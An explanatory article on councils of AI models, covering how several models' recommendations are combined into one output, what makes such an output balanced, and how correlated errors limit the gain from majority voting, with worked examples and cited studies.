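# Councils of AI models: combining several recommendations into one balanced output

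## What a council of models is and how it reaches one answer

A council of AI models is a set of models that each make a recommendation on the same question, together with a procedure that combines their recommendations into one output. The recommendation may be a diagnosis, a forecast or a robot's next move. Long before today's chatbots, machine-learning researchers trained several classifiers and let them vote, under the name of ensemble learning. In *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) survey methods for applying this idea to large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Their reason for combining models is that models differ in architecture, size and training data and can give quite different answers to the same question, so a user who consults only one is relying on having chosen a suitable model.

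Each participant in a council is called a member. Members can be separate models, or one model can play several members under different prompts. Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning, Verification and Decision Making* (2026) describes a council in which one model plays several roles, including a skeptic, an implementation lead and an equity and accessibility reviewer. A member can also be a component inside a single agent. For example, a self-driving car might have one component that recommends the action that gets the passenger home soonest and another that recommends the action that keeps the most distance from other cars. Such a component is called a sub-policy, meaning that it recommends an action based on its own aim or viewpoint but does not control the agent alone.

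A member's recommendation is whatever it submits, and the form of that recommendation matters. In an invented example, a storm is two days away from a coastal city, and the mayor must decide whether to evacuate. Five members, A to E, advise her. The city's emergency plan calls for evacuation if the chance of dangerous flooding is 30% or more. A and B put the chance at 20%, C at 25%, D at 70% and E at 90%.

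If the members hand over only "evacuate" or "stay", the mayor has three votes for staying and two for leaving, and a majority rule keeps everyone at home. If they hand over their probabilities, the average is 45%, and the city evacuates. The five estimates are the same in both cases. The votes leave out how far D and E stand above the threshold and how close C is to it. (This does not yet make the average the better guide. D and E may both have relied on the same faulty tide gauge.)

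### What each form of recommendation allows

| Form | What member D might hand over | Ways to combine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | "Evacuate" | Count votes, equal or weighted |
| Ranking | Full evacuation, then low-lying districts only, then stay | Give points for each place, or compare the options pair by pair |
| Probability | 70% chance of dangerous flooding | Average, equal or weighted |
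| Action score | Full evacuation +40, low-lying districts +25, stay −60 | Add up the scores for each action |
| Text | A two-page memo with reasons | Pick one memo, or have a model write a new one |

These forms can mostly be converted in only one direction. A probability and a threshold give a yes or no, and scores give a ranking, but nobody can recover the 70% from the word "evacuate". The choice of form also affects which compromises a council can find. For example, all five members might rank evacuating the low-lying districts second, but a ballot with two options would not show this.

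Even the simplest form needs some preparation, because a program can only count answers that match, and models rarely word things identically. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes a web tool that asks 12 models for their top three of anything and tallies the results like an Olympic medal table. The tool uses another model, Gemini Flash, to decide when different names refer to the same thing, such as "Rock of Cashel" and "Cashel Rock" in a list of Ireland's best castles. The result therefore depends on that model's judgement, even though the counting rule is fixed.

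A sub-policy's score for an action is often an action value, the total future reward it predicts if the agent takes that action now. Adding these scores makes sense only if every member uses the same unit. If C scores the options in lives and E scores them in dollars, E's scores will largely determine the totals because its numbers are larger.

Text is the hardest form to combine. *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (2024), an earlier survey, attributes this to the difference between a classifier, which chooses from a list of labels, and an LLM, which writes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Two memos can't be averaged. Chen and colleagues describe several ways around this. A program can measure how similar the texts are and keep the one that most resembles the others, which is roughly equivalent to a majority vote. It can have the models score one another's texts and keep the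 highest scorer. It can also select a few good answers and pass them to a model that writes a new one. This last method is synthesis in the proper sense, because the result may be a text that no member wrote.

A more radical method combines the models' probabilities instead of their finished text. Before an LLM writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program can average these probabilities across models, choose a token from the average, append it to the text so far, feed that text back to all the models, and repeat until they have produced a single memo. But different models split words into different tokens, so their probabilities cannot be averaged directly. Chen and colleagues report several fixes, the simplest of which merges the vocabularies into one large dictionary and maps each model's probabilities onto it. Averaging also requires access to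 the probabilities, which a user who sees only finished answers does not have.

All of these procedures use an aggregation rule, an aggregator model, or a mixture of the two. An aggregation rule is a fixed formula, such as a majority or an average, so the same answers always give the same output and anyone can check the arithmetic. An aggregator model is a language model that reads the members' answers and writes a combined one. It can work with answers that disagree about the facts, the options and the question itself, where no formula would apply. However, nobody can directly see how much weight it gave each member, and it can add mistakes of its own.

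### Karpathy's LLM Council, step by step

The best-known system of this kind is LLM Council, a weekend project that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, released in November 2025. VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing* reports that he wanted to read a book with several models. The default members were the leading models of four companies at the time: GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.0 Pro from Google and Grok 4 from xAI. The user types a question into a page much like ChatGPT's, and the program then goes through three stages.

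1. The program sends the question to all the members at once. Each writes its answer without seeing any other.
2. The program removes the models' names, labels the answers Response A, Response B and so on, and sends the whole set back to every member. Each member comments on the strengths and weaknesses of every response and ends with a ranking from best to worst.
3. One model, the chairman, receives the original question, all the answers and all the reviews, and writes the final text.

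The removal of names in the second stage is there to stop a model from favouring a response because of who wrote it. Karpathy's own description, which Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reprints, has the models "review and rank each other's work". That wording suggests that a member skips its own answer. It does not, at least in the version that Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, adapted from his code for cases of eye disease. There each of the four members ranks all four responses, its own included, with the labels hiding which one that is. (A model may still recognise its own style.)

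The chairman receives the rankings as advice and does not have to adopt the top-ranked answer. How much the rankings count depends on the chairman's instructions. Misaghi and colleagues rewrote these to have the chairman draw on the best elements of the highly ranked responses, include points on which the models agree, and settle disagreements in favour of the higher-ranked view. They also forbade any mention of the council, so that the graders in their study could not tell a council's answer from a single model's. In the storm case, a mayor who received such an answer would read one confident memo without learning that the members had split three to two.

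Misaghi and colleagues call the procedure deliberation, but no member revises its answer after reading the others. In the stricter sense of deliberation, members see one another's recommendations and may change their own before the decision. In Karpathy's default set-up, the chairman, Gemini 3, is also a member of the council, so one model answers the question, helps to rank the answers and then writes the verdict.

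Karpathy made no large claims for the project. He described it as "99% vibe-coded", meaning that AI assistants wrote nearly all of it, and when he released the code he wrote, "I'm not going to support it in any way." According to VentureBeat, his impression was that the council's members kept ranking GPT-5.1 first and Claude last, while he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. One reader's taste is little evidence of which model is better, but it does suggest that the models' rankings in the second stage may not match the user's preferences.

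The AI search company Perplexity later released Model Council, a commercial product with a similar structure. LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026) gives the release date as 5 February 2026. The user picks three models, which answer independently. A separate synthesiser model reviews their answers and, according to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*, produces a single one. The product also shows the user the disagreement, unlike a chairman who must conceal the council. Mint describes a table showing where the models agree, where they differ and which points appear in only one answer.

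### Arrangements that resemble a council

Several other ways of using more than one model have similar names. In routing, a program predicts which model will handle a question best, often taking cost into account, and sends the question to that model alone. Chen and colleagues count this as a kind of ensemble because several models are available, but only one makes a recommendation, so there is nothing to combine. If a router picked member E for the storm, the mayor would hear "90%" and would not know that three other models would have recommended staying. A cascade is similar, but it sends the question to a cheap model first and to a stronger one only if the first answer looks too uncertain.

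Division of labour gives each model a different part of the job. Microsoft's Researcher, a tool for writing research reports, offers both this arrangement and a council, as gauravanand's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), explains. In Critique mode, one model plans the work, searches and writes a draft, and a second model checks the sources, looks for gaps and improves the text. In Council mode, a model from Anthropic and a model from OpenAI each write a complete report on the same question, and a judge model summarises where they agree and differ. If one member of the council is removed, the other still answers the whole question, whereas Critique without its drafting model has nothing to review.

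By that test, the Duke list mixes two kinds of role. Its skeptic can judge a whole proposal, but its citation checker can only check whether the references are sound. Real systems often mix the two, and this does little harm as long as nobody counts the citation checker's approval as a vote for the proposal.

Adversarial debate is less like a council than it looks. The organiser assigns two models to opposite sides, they argue, and a judge picks the winner. A debater assigned to argue for staying will do so whatever the forecast, so its argument may help the judge a great deal without showing what the model would have recommended if left free. The council's three-to-two split over the storm is evidence because the models chose their own sides, unlike the one-to-one split that the organiser of a debate fixes in advance.

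### What to compare a council with

A council "works" if it does better than something else, and researchers often make three comparisons. Suppose the city has records of 100 past storms and knows whether evacuation was right in each.

The best member is the one with the highest average performance, say E, which gives the right answer for 80 of the 100 storms. A council has to beat this baseline, since a city that knew E was the best could consult E alone. The baseline is higher than the members' average performance, which many comparisons use instead. Misaghi and colleagues, for example, first compare each council with the pooled performance of its four models. A fair test also has to identify the best member using different storms from those in the comparison. Otherwise, a member that was merely lucky on these 100 will look better than it is.

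The oracle is a hypothetical selector that picks the best answer any member gave for each storm. Suppose E was wrong about 20 storms and, for 12 of those, at least one other member was right. The oracle then scores 92. Nobody can build it, because it would have to know the right answers beforehand, but it shows that choosing among the members' answers could improve on E's score of 80 by at most 12 points. All five members were wrong about the other eight storms. With longer answers, synthesis could in principle exceed this limit by joining a correct part of one memo to a correct part of another.

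Self-consistency uses one model instead of several, sampling it repeatedly and taking the most frequent answer. The answers can differ because an LLM normally picks its words partly at random. Chen and colleagues describe a method of this kind, Agent-Forest, which extends it to open-ended text by keeping the response most similar to the rest. A council also makes many calls to models, and many calls to one model may already help, since some of its random errors will cancel out. LLM Council with four members makes nine calls for each question: four answers, four reviews and the chairman's text. To tell whether the variety of its members improves the result, one would need to compare it with what the best member achieves in nine attempts.

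## What it means for an output to be balanced

A city can measure how often a council was right about storms only if it later learns which storms flooded the streets. Many questions can't be checked this way. If the mayor asks five models whether 16-year-olds should vote, no later event will show which was correct. She may want a council mainly because she expects a more balanced answer than one model would give. "Balanced" has at least four meanings here, and an output can be balanced in one sense and badly unbalanced in another.

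A balanced answer can be accurate because the models' errors cancel, as when some overestimate a flood and others underestimate it. It can be a fair trade-off between competing aims, such as saving lives and saving money. It can be representative, including the range of reasonable views. Or it can merely be moderate, sitting between the proposed positions or avoiding a firm tone.

An output can easily be balanced in one of these senses but not another. If the true chance of flooding is 95%, a council whose errors cancel will report a number near 95%, which is accurate but not moderate. A good trade-off can also be extreme. Suppose a seafront hospital has 40 patients, and moving each of them is cheap and safe. Weighing cost against lives favors moving all 40, so a recommendation to move 20 would be moderate but a poor trade-off. A memo that sets out the best cases for voting at 16 and at 18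 represents both camps, but it makes no trade-off, because the mayor still has to choose.

Moderation is probably the easiest of the four to produce. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tried prompting models to reflect diverse values and perspectives. The models often fell into a fixed template ("on one hand", "on the other", "therefore") and did not reliably cover more of the relevant values.

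### False balance

Suppose five models are asked whether antibiotics cure influenza. Three answer no, because influenza is caused by a virus and antibiotics act on bacteria, and two answer yes. An aggregator model instructed to respect every member might write that experts disagree. This describes the panel fairly well but misrepresents medical opinion, an error called false balance or bothsidesism. A majority vote would have avoided it here.

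False balance is treating a question that has a correct answer as if it had only reasonable ones. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines both kinds of answer. A correct answer is one that people can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or that significant parts of the population agree with.

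The second definition, though, could count a false belief as "reasonable" just because many people hold it. If millions of people believed that antibiotics cure influenza, that belief would qualify. Sorensen and colleagues allow for further top-down restrictions, so in practice somebody has to decide which popular beliefs to leave out. They acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest that a model could state the support or certainty behind each answer, but note that the LLMs of the time struggled to do this. In the influenza case, the reader needs to know how strong the medical evidence is, so "three of five models" would be the wrong figure to give.

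Disagreement within a council is also a poor test of whether a question is open. A council may split on a settled question because two members are faulty, or agree on a contested one because its members are similar.

### The argument that leanings cancel

The usual argument for a balanced council is roughly that every model leans in some direction, but different models lean in different directions, spread about evenly around the right point. Combining the models would therefore remove the leanings.

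Averaging the members' answers gives the right answer only if their leanings cancel out. Let *t* be the right point on some scale and *b* a member's leaning, so that the member's answer is *t* + *b*. The average of *n* members is then *t* + (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ)/*n*. With leanings of +4, +1 and −5, the average is exactly *t*. With leanings of +2, +5 and +8, it is 5 points too high, which is worse than the least biased member's error of 2 points. The members of this second council disagree by up to 6 points, but their leanings don't cancel out because they are all in the same direction.

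Some older evidence counts against symmetry. Sorensen and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 which found that many LLMs skewed male, White, American, liberal and wealthy in perspective. If all the members of a council share a slant like that, averaging their outputs preserves it. But the models studied are several generations old, so the findings don't show which way the models of 2026 lean, or how far. A council could also be symmetric on one question and lopsided on another, for instance if its members disagree about taxes but agree about immigration.

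The argument also assumes that there is a right answer, as there is for the flood. For the voting age, the leanings would have to be symmetric around something else, perhaps the middle of public opinion, which differs between countries and decades. So even if a council's leanings cancelled perfectly, its output would only match a reference point that somebody chose.

Finally, the method of combining recommendations must also be neutral. An equal average gives every member the same weight. An aggregator model may have its own leanings, which can enter the final text even if the members' leanings cancel out.

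### The membership sets the midpoint

Suppose a city asks three models how many of ten shopping streets it should close to cars, and they answer 2, 5 and 8. The average and the median (the middle value) are both 5. The city then adds two models similar to the third, which also answer 8. The average rises to 6.2 and the median to 8. If the new models had resembled the first and answered 2, the average would have fallen to 3.8 and the median to 2, even though the streets, the traffic and the evidence were the same.

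The 12-model panel at Magic Numbers shows the same dependence in a real tool. Its builder chose six American models, five Chinese and one European, a mix he calls arbitrary. He scored each model by how well its top three matched the consensus of the other eleven, with 1 for perfect agreement. The Chinese models averaged 0.47, the American ones 0.38 and the European one 0.36. The Chinese models may be more conventional, but as the builder points out, five models with a shared style also help to create the consensus he measures them against. The Chinese model Qwen scored only 0.38, which is some evidence against a single bloc. The scores come from a few hundred casual questions and measure agreement rather than accuracy.

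In a more formal test, Feng and colleagues trained small models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media, mostly American, and combined them into a council. They then compared its answers with opinion surveys from several countries. The council improved the match most for the United States, by 25.8%, and least for Nigeria, by 9.3%. Adding a model trained on texts about Asian culture improved the match with Asian surveys by 5.2% on average, and adding one trained on texts about African culture improved the match with African surveys by 6.7%. Replacing the original members with culture models worsened the match with American surveys. Whether a new member improves the balance therefore depends on whose opinions the output should match.

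### How alike different models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that adding models from different companies may not add much variety. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. A program then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means practically identical.

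The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which were made by companies in different countries. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Random pairs of answers in the study scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, so they had no reason to be alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The low end of Jiang and colleagues' range is therefore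 about what two answers with different ideas would score.

Part of the effect remains, because between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues found. However, their figure comes from a test of repetition within single models, so it is less directly relevant to a council.

The metaphors may be better evidence than the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and record what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, compared with 90.2% of the answers from the 43 older models. A council of these models would very often be choosing among river metaphors. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and nobody has collected a matching set of human answers. People have compared time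 to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human habit.

The most effective rewordings of the request, such as asking the model to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the researchers could classify. They did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

None of this measures slant, since models can choose the same metaphor and still differ over taxation. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published direct test of the claim that a panel of leading models from different companies balances out political bias. Such a test would put contested political questions to the panel and check whether the combined answer is less slanted than the members' own.

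### Representing views instead of merging them

If a question has no right answer, a council can aim to represent different views instead. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this, which they call kinds of pluralism.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about the voting age, such a model would set out the main positions. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever viewpoint the user specifies, such as a conservative or Buddhist one. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of a country opposes voting at 16, about 60% of the model's replies oppose it, so any single reply may give only one side.

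All three versions have weaknesses. The Overton version depends on who decides which views fall inside the window. Steering can reduce a group to a stereotype. Matching a population's opinions reproduces the harmful ones in proportion, and a chatbot with users worldwide has no obvious population to match.

Feng and colleagues built a council with three output modes. Six small "community models", trained on news and social media, each write a comment on the user's question, and a larger model produces the output. In Overton mode, the larger model summarises all the comments. In steerable mode, it picks the comment that best fits the requested viewpoint and bases its answer on that. In distributional mode, it estimates the probability of each possible answer separately for each comment, and the program averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

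The Overton mode covered 68.5% more values than the alternatives on average, though from a low base, according to a program that checked the answers against a list of values relevant to each situation. With ChatGPT as the larger model, the answers still covered only about 29% of the listed values, or 38% when the pool also included culture models. Including a viewpoint on the panel also does not guarantee that it appears in the output. On average, only 51.2% of the community models' comments were reflected in the final answer, and 33.8% of the answer's sentences had no basis in any comment. The larger models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may summarise more faithfully.

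A council may not be necessary to produce Overton-style answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training one small model to give them directly, without community models or a summariser.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-tested system for finding common ground uses people's views as input. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works with small groups, typically of five people.

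1. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the leading statements.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
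5. The system drafts and selects revised statements, and the participants vote again.

In 75 groups, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who was trained and promised a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority view, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority. The mediators were not professionals, so the result is little evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals.

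Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussions, but it did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to the minority, using embeddings to place each text between "agree" and "disagree". On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its weight in the first statements was proportional, at 0.29. After the round of criticism, it rose to 0.36. This is more than the minority's share of the group, but it may give the minority something it can accept, so whether it is fairer depends on the kind of representation one wants.

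The machine does not check facts, so a statement that fairly reflects a badly informed group may still be wrong. If all five members of a group believed that antibiotics cure influenza, the machine could produce a clear, popular and representative statement that repeats their error.

Other critics object to the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never held that discussion should be designed to end in consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández see the approach as a technical fix that takes the politics out of political questions. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated these objections, noting that a group statement can report several opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve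 democratic deliberation*, they concede that maximising endorsement in very large groups could also produce short, bland statements, which would be moderate but not representative. They propose splitting 1,000 people into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages, so that participants can inspect the statements at every level.

One alternative is to produce a set of statements instead of a single one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Generative Social Choice, which takes this approach. With 100 people and five statements, the method writes a statement, adds it to the set, and counts the 20 people who support it most as satisfied. A sizeable minority can then get its own statement without having to influence the majority's.

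*Habermolt* (2026) instead automates more, having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because the need to read, write and come back as a discussion develops limits how many take part. This makes the process similar to a council of models. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of models playing people with given beliefs ended in agreement more often than the human groups they were imitating. The task was a reasoning problem, and the effect may differ on political questions. If it does carry over, a council of representatives would report more agreement than the public has, and minority views would be the most likely to be left out of the result.

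## Why many votes can beat one, and how shared errors undo this

When a question has a right answer, there is a mathematical argument for asking several models and taking a vote. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority of fairly reliable voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and that its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

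The theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Its two main premises are competence and independence. Competence means each voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct option. Independence means learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong.

Suppose five models advise the mayor about evacuation, and each is right about 70% of storms. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are. There are ten ways to choose three models out of five, so the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. The chance is 36.0% for exactly four and 16.8% for all five. In total, the majority has an 83.7% chance of being right, almost 14 percentage points higher than any single model. With fifteen such models, the majority is right about 95% of the time.

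Voting helps because independent errors often fall on different storms. The majority of five is wrong only if at least three models fail on the same storm, which happens on about one storm in six. But voting lowers accuracy when each model is wrong more often than right. If each model were right only 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right 31.7% of the time, and adding more models would lower that further.

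### Voters who never meet can still err together

Having council members answer separately isn't enough to make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still be affected by common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts, methods or conditions. If all five models take the water level from the same faulty tide gauge, they will probably all be wrong about that storm. Language models may have many such causes in common. Their training texts probably overlap a great deal, and a council normally sends every member the same prompt, including any misleading details.

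One way to repair the theorem is to group cases that have the same common causes, such as all the storms during which the gauge was broken. Independence is plausible again within that group, because once the broken gauge is taken into account, one model's error gives no further information about another's. If the models are also right more than half the time in every such group, Condorcet's conclusion still follows.

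But the models probably aren't competent when the gauge is broken. Each might then be right about only 30% of storms, so the majority of a large council would nearly always be wrong. Holding more common causes fixed makes it more plausible that the votes are independent, but less plausible that the voters are competent in every group of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the two premises.

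A weaker version of the theorem avoids the tension. It still assumes that votes are independent within each group of cases, but it only requires the voters' competence to be any given amount above one half at least as often as it is the same amount below. For example, competence must be 70% at least as often as it is 30%. Larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their reliability no longer approaches certainty.

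Suppose each model is right 70% of the time on three-fifths of the storms and 30% of the time on the rest. One model is then right 54% of the time, a majority vote of five 56.7% and a majority vote of fifteen 59%. Adding more models never raises this above 60%, because the majority of a very large group is right about almost every easier storm and wrong about almost every harder one. The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that it is more sensible to conclude that larger groups are more reliable than that huge groups are infallible, since only the second conclusion is an artifact of unjustified premises.

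### When extra votes make the answer worse

Even the weaker condition can fail. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. Each model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones, and the models' errors are independent within each kind.

| Votes | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
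| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 15 | almost 100% | 21.3% | 60.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones, so the council improves overall. Going from three to five adds only 1.9 points on the easy questions, where there is little left to gain, and lowers accuracy by 3.5 on the hard ones. With more than five votes, accuracy barely rises on the easy questions and keeps falling on the hard ones. This mixture fails the weaker condition because the models' competence is 40% on half the questions and 60% on none.

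Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, gave an early demonstration of this effect with a language model. They called OpenAI's GPT-3.5 many times on each question and took the most frequent answer, a method known as self-consistency. On a set of 500 claims to fact-check, accuracy first rose and then fell as calls per claim increased from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, a single call gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so more calls made the vote more likely to be correct. On another, a single call gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with enough calls the vote was always wrong.

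They also derived a formula for the best number of votes when there are two options and two levels of difficulty. For the mixture in the table, it gives 2.8, which rounds to three. All the votes in their experiments came from one old model. The result therefore applies to a council only to the extent that the same questions are hard for different models. If different questions were hard for each member, the others could often outvote it on those questions.

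### The effective number of votes

Error correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how much two models' errors tend to coincide. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. If two models are each wrong 30% of the time, both are wrong on 9% of questions at ρ = 0 and on 19.5% at ρ = 0.5.

A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of votes. For *n* members with an average error correlation of ρ:

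effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula compares variances in the share of correct votes. If the errors are independent, the variance is inversely proportional to *n*. If they are correlated, it is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as large, so the council averages out errors only as well as a smaller number of independent voters would. With ρ = 0.5, fifteen votes are equivalent to 15/8, or about 1.9, independent votes, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

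Researchers have mostly applied the formula to panels of "judges", models that grade text or compare other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten judges with freely downloadable weights each choose the better of two answers 1,133 times. The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), a system that labels e-commerce data, had 21 configurations, some of which used models from the same family.

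| Panel | Members | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Limit with unlimited members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

(The limits are 1/ρ and assume that new members would be as correlated as the existing ones.)

In Kohli's task, judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had kept the same individual error rates and erred independently.

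The answer key, which was the majority opinion of 100 people, may explain part of this. Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

Hard items could also explain why the judges failed together, but Kohli found that difficulty accounted for only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on this task. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so the result doesn't rule out shared failures on items that people find obvious but every language model finds hard.

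The effective number of votes also doesn't determine whether a council is accurate. In the mixture of easy and hard questions, the error correlation is about 0.27, so an unlimited council has 3.6 effective votes, yet it is right less often than one model. In the table, *SynthAVE*'s panel outperformed every individual judge with 2.6 effective votes, while Kohli's, with 2.2, was level with its best member on one set of items and worse on two others. The formula measures only how much random variation averaging removes, not whether the remaining, shared part of the judgement is right.

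### The ceiling on accuracy

Finding the best accuracy that correlated models can reach requires a fuller description of how their errors arise. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) provides one for questions with two options. In this description, every council member gets a hidden score on each question and errs if the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all members and might represent the question's difficulty or a shared blind spot. The rest is specific to each member. The correlation between the members' scores determines the size of the common part.

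As the council grows, the peculiar parts cancel out and the common part stays. An unlimited council is therefore wrong whenever the common part alone is bad enough to push most members below the threshold. If each member's accuracy is *a*, the council's error rate tends to:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*) / √ρ)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the point *x*, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, finds the point for a given share. With *a* = 70%, Φ⁻¹(0.3) is −0.524. At ρ = 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives −0.742, and 22.9% of the curve lies below that point. The council can therefore be right at most 77.1% of the time, while fifteen independent members would reach 95%. The ceiling is 88.0% at ρ = 0.2 and 71.0% at ρ = 0.9, which is barely better than one member.

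This ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, not between errors, so the error correlations in the table above can't go into this formula. For models that are right 70% of the time, a score correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.32.

Under these assumptions, no other way of counting the votes would raise the ceiling, because the formula describes the best possible rule. But the assumptions are strict: all members are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated, and the rule uses only the votes. A mayor who also read the models' reasons might notice that all five cite the same gauge.

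Turkmen and colleagues estimated that the scores of 12 models had an average correlation of 0.55 on statements made from medical exam questions. Synthetic errors generated from their statistical model closely matched how often several real models failed at once, which supports using it for this kind of question. For judging whether a film review was positive, the average correlation was 0.90. Each model was right 91% to 96% of the time on that task, and at such low error rates, a score correlation of 0.90 means that two models share roughly two-thirds of their errors.

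### How often models make the same mistake

Models that fail on the same question do harm even when there are only two options. With more options, the harm also depends on whether they give the same wrong answer. If six of ten models are wrong but split their votes among three wrong options, the four correct votes may still win. If all six choose the same wrong option, they outvote the other four.

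*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on two public leaderboards. The analysis covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

On the smaller leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, matched on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

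The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting, so people who had never met might also pick the same ones. This matters little for a vote, because shared wrong answers harm it whatever their cause.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for which models came from the same company. This result is more worrying for councils, because a council of the strongest models from several companies may be less varied than it appears. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the pattern, since very accurate models would be marked wrong together on questions they had answered correctly.

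#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A more recent study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models, including newer ones, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet search. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

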